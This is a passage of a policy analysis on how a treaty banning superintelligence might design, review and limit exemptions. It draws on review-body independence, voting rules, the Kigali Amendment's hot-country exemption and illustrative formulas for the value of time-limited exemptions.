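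Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can yet strictly "verify" or "audit" safety. The field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might undermine human control, and Cotra argues that researchers can't develop standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgments. That is a good reason to publish as much as possible, though details of a faster training method would help anyone trying to break a superintelligence ban. A second team that the company had no part in choosing could check the redacted evidence and publish whether it agreed with the conclusions.

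### What independence requires

A review body can lose its independence through the way its members get their jobs, money, information or permission to speak. The table compares the two existing arrangements with what a body reviewing exemptions would need.

| | UN panel | METR at Anthropic | Body reviewing AI exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | The company invites the evaluator | Parties appoint from an open call, for one fixed term; exemption holders have no say |
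| Pay and funding | Voluntary donations, which the UN makes public | No payment from Anthropic, but free use of its models | Compulsory contributions and fees, paid into a common fund |
| Conflicts of interest | Members must disclose them | Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company | Disclosure, no shares, and no vote on a recent or future employer |
| Access to models | None | Similar to an employee's | A treaty right to models, logs and staff |
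| Publication | Full discretion over content | No company veto, but redactions | Prompt publication; the full evidence goes to the treaty body |

Donors to the UN panel's first report included the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Nothing suggests that they influenced it. But a body that could suspend a donor country's largest AI company would be weaker if that country could respond by withholding its money the following year.

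A company that gives reviewers access can withdraw it if it dislikes their results. METR relies to a minor degree on free use of Anthropic's models, and more on Anthropic's offices and internal systems. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could publish a complaint but could not finish the work. A treaty should make access a condition of the exemption, so any company that shuts out the assessors also has to stop training.

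Conflicts of interest are hardest to avoid when experts work for exemption holders. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the UN panel's forty members have their primary jobs at large American technology companies, even though governments broadly agreed that the panel needed protection from the industry. The resolution limits the panel to two members from any one employer and requires members to disclose their interests, but it doesn't specify when a member must stand aside.

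Excluding everyone with industry experience would leave few people who understand the most advanced systems, since only a handful of companies train them. A review body could hear company engineers as witnesses without giving them a vote. Former employees could serve after selling their shares, but not on cases that involve their old employer. The rules also have to cover jobs members take after they leave the body, because an assessor who hopes to join a company next spring has much the same reason to please it as one who works there now. For perhaps two years after leaving, members should be barred from working for any company whose exemption they reviewed. This restriction would be expensive for people whom AI companies want to hire, so the treaty would have to provide for higher pay.

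### When competent people disagree

Independent experts with full access to the evidence can still disagree with a developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR, which had also seen the private evidence, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If crossing such a threshold ended an exemption, the outcome would depend on whose judgment was binding.

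*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often people disagree on a related task, judging which of two AI safety proposals is better. On 92 pairs labeled by experts, humans would match the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model matched them 60% of the time, and guessing would match them 50% of the time.

The 77% measures agreement with other experts, who may be wrong. Suppose each label came from one person, the people tested were as reliable as the labellers, and everyone's mistakes were independent. If each person is right with probability q, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this equal to 0.77 gives q ≈ 0.87, so people could be more accurate than the 77% suggests. They could also be less accurate if they and the labellers shared the same mistaken ideas. Picking the better of two research proposals also requires different skills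 from deciding whether a model is safe to exempt. The result shows that reasonable specialists will often differ, and that AI judges were not ready to replace them.

A panel can be more accurate than its individual members if their mistakes are independent. Suppose, for illustration, each of nine assessors has a 77% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 23% chance of wrongly condemning a safe one. The table shows how the number of votes needed for a suspension affects both error rates.

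| Votes needed out of nine | Dangerous models missed | Safe models suspended |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 13% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 3.5% |

A bare majority misses 3.5% of dangerous models and suspends 3.5% of safe ones, while a single assessor makes each error 23% of the time. If four votes are enough to suspend a model, the panel misses far fewer dangerous models but suspends about one safe model in eight. That may be the better choice if a missed danger could be catastrophic and a suspension lasts only a few weeks. Real assessors read the same papers and run the same tests, so their errors would overlap and the panel would do worse than the table shows. Giving the case to two teams that choose their own tests would help more than adding members to one team.

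A panel should also publish its disagreements. The UN panel's preliminary report presents a broad consensus and states that no member has to endorse every point, so readers can't tell which members doubted which findings. The judges in the whaling case recorded their votes and wrote dissents. Governments deciding whether to renew an exemption would learn a great deal from a 5–4 split, especially if all four dissenters had tested the model themselves.

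### Sovereignty and rival panels

Governments may be less willing to accept a review body the more power it has. Finke considers a council of AI safety experts whose approval would decide when a ban on advanced AI could loosen. A government might disagree with the council about which dangers matter most, for example by worrying more about mass unemployment than about systems escaping control. Governments might also collectively be more or less cautious than the council. Finke argues that they would see the arrangement as a limit on their sovereignty and would be less likely to join. Finke's five-year plan therefore requires the parties to agree to the conditions.

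The American vote against the UN panel supports this argument, since the United States objected to a body that can only write reports. But Finke's council would decide the future of the whole ban. A body that could only suspend exemptions would take much less power from governments, because it could never loosen the treaty and governments could vote to lift its suspensions. Finke also observes that governments accepted nuclear inspections, then unprecedented, because they considered nuclear war an unacceptable risk. Governments that had signed a superintelligence ban would presumably take a similar view of AI.

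Finke suggests also easing the problem by asking the experts narrower questions. A council will inevitably make political judgments if it has to estimate the chance of human extinction, but it will make fewer if it only has to say whether a model can do AI research unaided. The treaty can state in advance that a yes suspends the exemption, so that governments make the political choice themselves when they sign.

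National review bodies would be easier for governments to accept, but they may not be independent. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators that are adequately independent of political decisions. Such independence is hard to expect in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party. In 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share offering of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. Local governments also have a reason to protect local companies, because they gain from those companies' success. During a clean-air campaign between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitors to protect their industries. Local officials could protect an AI laboratory in similar ways if it had become a source of regional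 pride.

But cheating in the clean-air campaign declined once Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed the local authorities. In civil nuclear power, Chinese agencies under party control work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A treaty may therefore not need independent regulators in China if the country has competent ones and lets outsiders repeat their measurements. The treaty would need the same protection elsewhere, including in democracies such as Japan, whose government approved its own whalers' research permits for about three decades.

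If the United States and China each set up a panel and each panel cleared its own country's models, the treaty would repeat the mistake of the whaling convention. The drafters could instead make use of the rivalry by having each panel test the other country's exempt systems and letting either panel suspend an exemption for, say, 60 days. A third group, with members from neither country, would then decide whether the evidence justified the suspension. Companies would reasonably worry about espionage, so the rule against taking copies would have to cover model weights too. Each panel might also raise false alarms to slow its rival. Publishing how often the third group rejected each panel's suspensions would make such abuse harder to hide.

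## What each device costs in support

Every safeguard on exemptions takes something from a potential supporter of the treaty, and some supporters matter far more than others. A superintelligence ban can work without the support of a medical software company, but not without the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers. Companies, patients and campaigners matter mainly through their influence on governments.

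### Whose support is at stake

The American president, Donald Trump, currently rejects the whole idea. Roll Call reported that in September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described superintelligence as a race that the United States was winning. Accounts differ on what he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" in place of "robust". Opposing "robust" regulation would rule out a strict domestic law as well as a treaty, while "globalist" is aimed mainly at treaties. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, also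 has "robust" and found no new order or rule in the remarks.

Under either wording, drafting the exemptions better would not answer the objection. The support lost by adding a sunset clause matters in practice only if the US government first changes its position on a ban.

China's position leaves more room for a treaty. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control. Prokerala reported that he also urged the region's economies to use AI to upgrade their industries. A government that wants both control and wide adoption would care a great deal about what a treaty exempts.

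Countries that build few advanced models want the benefits of AI without having to ask a foreign government for them. Days before the summit, the United States had moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, Business Standard reported. These governments may suspect that an exemption procedure run by the United States and China would give others another way to control what happens in their data centres.

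Many governments support restraint in general terms. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) lists the calls made during one week in September. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. A government could agree with all of these calls and still refuse to sign a ban.

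The medical objection came as soon as Sanders and Casar announced their bill. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families, and that many of the worst risks remain speculative. It added that China would keep developing advanced AI whatever the United States did. An exemption for diagnostic tools answers only part of the medical objection, because ITIF expects the benefits to come from more capable systems in general, which a ban would stop. A treaty that bound China would answer the objection about China much better than a domestic law can. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more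 measured approach". Its chief executive had earlier urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable deal.

Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrict. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, who was speaking personally, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely result of current development. Anyone who believes that will judge an exemption mainly by the chance that it lets someone build superintelligence, and a treaty with a loose exemption could lose these supporters. But not all campaigners object to exemptions. Aguirre wants AI companies to prove that their systems are safe before building them, but also wants controllable AI tools that cure diseases. Some safety researchers would ask for an exemption of their own, because they study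 capable models and fear that a ban would slow their work.

Makers of narrow AI have a less obvious interest in a ban. A company that sells software for reading scans competes with general-purpose models that can increasingly do the same job. A ban would hold back those competitors, so the company has a commercial reason to support strict limits on general models, as long as its own exemption is secure.

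### Flexibility can attract members or empty the promise

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against judging a treaty by how well its members obey it. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), they call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. They argue that many treaties have excellent compliance because those treaties require little. The more a treaty requires, the more its members gain by cheating, so a deep agreement needs stronger punishments to hold together.

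Companies would probably comply with a superintelligence ban that had no limit on exemptions, since a company that wanted a larger training run could get permission for one. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was easy to observe partly because both governments gave up little by observing it. Widespread membership of an AI treaty would therefore be weak evidence of its value unless the exemptions were tight enough to stop something developers wanted to do.

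Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whose work Downs and colleagues were answering, think that states break treaties less often by choice than because the rules are unclear or the government lacks the means to comply. Both kinds of violation could occur with exemptions. A small hospital supplier that misreads the medical exemption needs clearer rules and some help, but a large laboratory that relabels a general model as a medical one probably understands the rules.

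Flexible terms can also make a demanding treaty easier to join. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) models escape clauses, which let a government temporarily suspend a trade commitment when domestic pressure becomes too strong. Governments in the model can't predict that pressure when they sign, so an escape clause makes them more willing to join, but using it has to carry a penalty. Without one, governments use the clause constantly and the promise becomes worthless. If the penalty is too high, nobody uses the clause, and a government under heavy pressure breaks the agreement outright. A moderate penalty can therefore work best, but drafters can't use the model to work out how large it should be.

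Applicants for an AI exemption could be required to pay a fee, publish a file of evidence, or give up some other benefit. A government that faced sudden demand for a medical tool could then get an exemption without leaving the treaty, and a company with only a weak need would have a reason not to apply.

Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) examines limited duration with more data, using a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Governments that were unsure how an agreement would turn out were more likely to give it an end date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is one of her main cases. West Germany and Italy were giving up nuclear weapons without knowing how this would affect their industries or security. They resisted a permanent commitment, and the negotiators settled on 25 years. Because the sample includes only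 concluded agreements, it can't show how many negotiations failed over rigid terms, and so it doesn't measure how many members join because of an end date.

Finke applies related work to AI, reasoning that a government's view of AI may change faster than its view of most other subjects, so it will want a plausible way out of an agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because developers have built a leading data centre in about that time. Koremenos and Allison Nau compared notice periods in 86 agreements. Four months falls at the 28th percentile, so most of those agreements make a departing member wait at least that long.

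This research concerns end dates and exits for commitments. An end date on an exemption has a different effect, because it gives the parties as a group more flexibility and the holder less security. A cautious government that isn't sure whether exempt medical models are safe may be more willing to sign if the exemption will come up for review. A carmaker's government may be less willing for the same reason.

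### The price of an expiry date

To get a rough sense of how much security the holder loses, suppose an exemption gives a company a benefit worth b at the start of each year, and the company values money a year from now at a fraction β of its value today. A permanent exemption is then worth b + βb + β²b + … = b / (1 − β), or 20b if β = 0.95.

Now suppose the exemption lasts L years and the parties renew it each time with probability r. The first term is worth b(1 − β^L) / (1 − β). After L years, the company has a probability r of being back where it began. The value V of the exemption therefore satisfies

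V = b(1 − β^L) / (1 − β) + rβ^L V.

Solving for V gives

V = b(1 − β^L) / [(1 − β)(1 − rβ^L)].

The table uses β = 0.95. The numbers are an illustration, since nobody has measured b or r for an AI exemption.

| Length of term | Renewal chance 50% | Renewal chance 80% | Renewal chance 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.6b | 7.0b | 13.7b |
| 3 years | 5.0b | 9.1b | 15.4b |
| 5 years | 7.4b | 11.9b | 17.1b |
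| 10 years | 11.5b | 15.4b | 18.6b |

A three-year exemption with an 80% chance of renewal is worth less than half as much as a permanent one. If the chance rises to 95%, the same exemption is worth as much as a ten-year one with an 80% chance. Drafters who need short terms because AI changes quickly could therefore win back much of the lost support by making renewal more predictable, for example by publishing the tests in advance and requiring a decision several months before the exemption ends.

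The loss also depends on how far ahead the holder looks. With a three-year term and an 80% chance of renewal, a start-up whose investors want quick returns (perhaps β = 0.87) would lose about 28% of the exemption's value, while a holder with β = 0.95 would lose 55%. Hospitals and carmakers plan many years ahead, so they would probably mind an expiry date more than a young software company would.

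The drawback of predictable renewal is that a company sure of renewal has little to fear from the expiry date. Expiry deters a company only to the extent that breaking the conditions lowers its chance of renewal. Suppose a company that keeps its system narrow wins renewal with probability r, but one that lets the system become more general during the term wins with a lower probability q. Measured at the start of the term, the company's expected loss from letting the system become more general is (r − q)β^L V. The next table applies this to a two-year exemption.

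| Renewal test | Chance if the system stays narrow | Chance if it drifts | Value of the exemption | Cost of drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 80% | 60% | 7.0b | 1.3b |
| Clear and lenient | 95% | 90% | 13.7b | 0.6b |
| Clear and accurate | 95% | 20% | 13.7b | 9.3b |

The lenient test wins back support but halves the already weak threat of non-renewal. The accurate test does better on both counts, because only careful companies can rely on renewal. Accuracy may be hard to achieve, since a company that knows exactly what inspectors will test can train its model to pass. The treaty body should therefore publish which abilities it forbids and how it will judge results, but keep the test questions secret and change them often.

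### An allowance for very hot countries

The parties to the Montreal Protocol wrote one exemption largely to win over reluctant countries. In Kigali in 2016, they agreed to reduce the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in air conditioners that also warm the climate. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes seven years of negotiations. Some substitutes worked less well in extreme heat, so governments in the Gulf and South Asia had reason to fear having to give up HFCs before they had another way to cool their buildings.

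IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, records that the exemption for hot countries was part of the package agreed in Kigali. The package also gave ten hot countries four more years before their use of HFCs had to stop growing, and promised developing countries money to make the change. C2ES (2016), a climate policy think tank, had argued a few months earlier that the Montreal Protocol's parties felt confident enough to accept strict limits on other chemicals because they could get narrow, temporary exemptions where there were no substitutes.

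Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, a country qualifies only if its peak monthly temperature averages above 35 °C in at least two months a year over ten consecutive years and it appears on a list of 34 named countries. The list guards against exemption creep. As the climate warms, more countries will pass the temperature test, but they won't get the exemption unless the parties add their names.

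The exemption covers only three kinds of air conditioner and lasts four years. A country must give notice a year before its limits begin, and again every four years if it wants to continue. The Protocol's technical panel, joined by outside experts on hot climates, assesses the substitutes and recommends which equipment to add or remove. The parties then decide whether to extend the exemption for up to four more years. They also promised a faster procedure to renew it on time where no feasible substitute exists, which gives countries some of the security that counts in the formula.

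A country that exempts HFCs can't receive money for them from the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' conversion costs. It must report those gases separately, and UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Reporting on consumption and production under the exemption for high-ambient-temperature parties* adds that exempt imports must be for domestic use. These conditions come close to the moderately burdensome escape clause that Rosendorff and Milner recommend.

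Few countries have wanted the high-ambient-temperature (HAT) exemption so far. Of the 34 listed countries, 25 had to freeze their use of HFCs in 2024. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Notification of intention to use the HAT exemption*, eight gave notice that they would use it, and at least four of them later withdrew. Benin said it no longer needed the exemption after preparing its national plan for reducing HFCs. The other nine listed countries, including Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Pakistan, don't face a freeze until 2028, so they have until about the start of 2027 to give notice. They are among the hottest countries on the list, so their choices will be a better test of demand for the exemption.

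By mid-2026, 173 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, and world production and consumption of HFCs had peaked in 2023. The exemption didn't prevent wide membership or early progress. We don't know how many countries it attracted, because the hottest ones also received later deadlines, and developing countries in general received money. The exemption's low use fits two explanations equally well. It may have reassured governments with almost no harm to the climate, much as the clause on peaceful explosions let China sign the test-ban treaty, or most of these governments may never have needed it.

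The exemption has already loosened another rule. Some hot countries still cool buildings with an older gas, HCFC-22, which the Protocol is phasing out separately. In the decision, the parties asked the Protocol's compliance bodies to put off judging, for 2025 and 2026, any country that exceeds its limits on this gas because of its exempt air conditioners. The country has to request the delay and keep to the schedule in other sectors. The parties agreed to consider two more years of delay, and possibly further delays after that. An AI treaty could have the same problem if officials overlooked a laboratory's breaches of the research rules because it had an exemption to train a medical model.

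A temperature test is also easier to trust than any test available for AI, because a government can't change its climate to qualify, while a company can easily describe a general model as medical. The closest equivalent would be a measure of need that the applicant doesn't control. For example, a country with fewer than a set number of radiologists per million people could be allowed to use exempt diagnostic models for longer. Officials could check the figure, and a software company could do little to change it. This would appeal to countries that want development benefits, and it would add little danger if it covered only the use of finished models and not the training of new ones.

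### What would satisfy the objectors

Capability ceilings most restrict developers of large general models and scientists whose projects need a lot of computation. They have little effect on companies whose tools are far below the limit, so before setting the ceiling, the treaty body could survey existing medical and industrial tools and promise their makers a stated margin above what they use now. That promise would have to cover the tools' performance rather than a fixed amount of computation, because the ceiling needs to fall as methods improve. Scientists with larger projects could receive money to run many small models and access to models trained before the treaty, neither of which requires a higher ceiling.

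Governments will judge the same ceiling differently. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and expects the size of the gap to affect what each country wants from an agreement. A common ceiling stops the leader from pulling further ahead and the follower from catching up by training a larger model. The American government would be giving up a race it thinks it is winning, and no margin for hospitals would make up for that. It would accept the ceiling only if it believed either that the race was too dangerous to win or that its lead was about to disappear.

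The strongest objections to sunset clauses would come from hospitals and from companies that need years to earn back an investment. A medical regulator might take a year to approve a new product, leaving only a year of sales under a two-year exemption. To address this, the treaty could keep the two-year limit for training but let hospitals use an unchanged model for six years at a time.

Suppose four-fifths of an exemption's value comes from permission to use the current model and one-fifth from permission to train a better one. If both permissions lasted two years with an 80% chance of renewal, the exemption would be worth 7.0b. If the permission to use the model instead lasted six years with a 95% chance of renewal, and the terms for training stayed the same, the exemption would be worth about 15.5b.

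Re-justification is hardest on small developers and on countries with few specialists who could prepare a file. Funding would address much of this objection, and the Kigali decision offers a model for spending it well. A fund could pay hospitals to move to smaller models, but only for uses that are no longer exempt. A health ministry would then have to choose between renewing an exemption and receiving a grant to replace the system. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the Protocol's fund had approved about $172 million by mid-2026 for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries. A fairly modest amount can therefore help many governments prepare, though replacing hospital systems might cost considerably more.

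Large companies would object more to showing assessors their secrets than to the work involved. Some will prefer having no exemption to being inspected, even if the assessors work on company premises, but that is an acceptable loss for a treaty.

Voting rules divide governments more than they divide companies. The United States and China won't want other members to approve exemptions over their objections, while smaller countries won't want those two to decide everything. The treaty could require 15 of 20 votes to add an exemption, including both powers' votes, but let any seven members suspend an existing one. Each power could then block a rival's new exemption but couldn't protect its own from suspension.

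That last part would be the hardest to win support for. Japan left the whaling commission after losing a vote, and either power might do the same if seven smaller countries halted one of its industries. A suspension could lapse after, say, 90 days unless the review body confirmed the danger. This concession gives up some protection, since the activity could resume if the review body deadlocked. The 90 days should therefore not begin until the company has given the assessors everything they asked for.

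Governments would object to a review body mainly because it would limit their sovereignty. The Kigali decision largely avoids this problem by having experts recommend and governments decide, but governments have more time to deliberate about air conditioners than about an AI model that can suddenly do research unaided. For such a model, nothing less than a limited power to suspend seems likely to work. Governments might accept that power more readily if each could nominate some of the candidates for assessor and demand a second team. Campaigners would lose little from these concessions, but they would have better reason to object if governments could also dismiss assessors mid-case.

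### Three packages

Negotiators would choose these devices together, because a concession on one can undo another. For example, a high ceiling matters less if exemptions end soon, and a strict vote matters less if renewals are automatic. The table shows three possible packages for a council of 20.

| | Light | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Fixed, well above current exempt tools | Falls threefold a year, starting well above most current exempt tools | Falls threefold a year, starting just above current exempt tools |
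| Length | Five years, and longer while a renewal is pending | Two years for training, six for using an unchanged model | One year, with one renewal |
| Proof at renewal | Short form | Full file for a changed model, repeated tests for an unchanged one | Full file every time |
| Votes to add an exemption | 11 | 15, including the United States and China | 20 |
| Votes to suspend one | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| Review body | Advises | Can suspend for 90 days | Can refuse permission |

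The best evidence concerns how the light package would fail. European officials took years to decide on applications to renew exemptions for lead, and the exemptions continued in the meantime. American officials renewed almost every exemption for digital locks once applicants only had to file a short form. Algorithmic progress would also weaken a fixed ceiling on computation. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after a five-year term and a four-year delay in deciding on renewal, the ceiling would permit models that would have required about 20,000 times as much computation at the start.

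Evidence for the middle package comes from separate parts of different treaties. Requiring repeated proof probably helped to shrink the critical uses of methyl bromide, and the Kigali exemption combined a narrow scope, a four-year term and expert review with very wide membership. No treaty has tested the whole package, let alone on a technology that improves as fast as AI. Governments also gave up much less by agreeing to replace a refrigerant than they would by giving up superintelligence.

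The strict package has almost no direct precedent, apart from the test-ban treaty's untested clause on peaceful explosions. Judging by Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments would probably treat an exemption this hard to get as if it didn't exist. The value formula also gives it a low value: a one-year exemption with an 80% chance of a single renewal is worth 1.8b. Under the light package, a five-year exemption with a 95% chance of renewal is worth 17.1b before counting any delay, and the middle package is worth about 15.5b.

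On these assumptions, an exemption holder loses about a tenth of the value in moving from the light package to the middle one, and almost nine-tenths in moving from the middle to the strict one. The comparison covers only the holders' side. It leaves out how governments would feel about foreign assessors and about a minority that can suspend their exemptions, which might matter more than the money.

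There is no evidence on how likely the United States and China are to sign any of the three packages, so estimates of membership rest on judgment. At present, the United States would reject all three. If a later government accepted the idea of a ban, the choice of package would depend on both how much protection each gave and how likely it was to be adopted. Suppose, as a guess, that exemptions would leave 40% of the treaty's protection intact under the light package, 80% under the middle one, and 95% under the strict one. If a failed treaty protects nobody, the expected protection is the share left intact multiplied by the chance that both countries join.

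The strict package then beats the middle one only if the two governments are at least 84% as likely to accept it as the middle one. That condition looks hard to meet because exemption holders would lose so much under the strict package. The light package beats the middle one only if the governments are more than twice as likely to accept it, which is harder to judge. Exemption holders would see little difference between the light and middle packages, but a government that refused on principle to let others suspend its exemptions might accept only the light one.

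Exempt AI may become harder to restrict over time, which would weaken the case for choosing the light package and expecting to tighten it later. Its makers would grow richer and more influential while the parties waited, and the improvements they sold would make their systems harder to give up. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, began in 1987 with fairly modest cuts, and its parties strengthened them repeatedly as substitutes appeared.

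In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that an agreement can end up deeper if it begins with the few states that want strict terms and admits others later on those terms. For AI, the first group would have to include both the United States and China, and it would need to keep advanced chips from everyone outside it. Countries that want development benefits might resent rules they had no part in writing, so the founders would probably have to offer them exempt medical tools, and money to use them, from the start.
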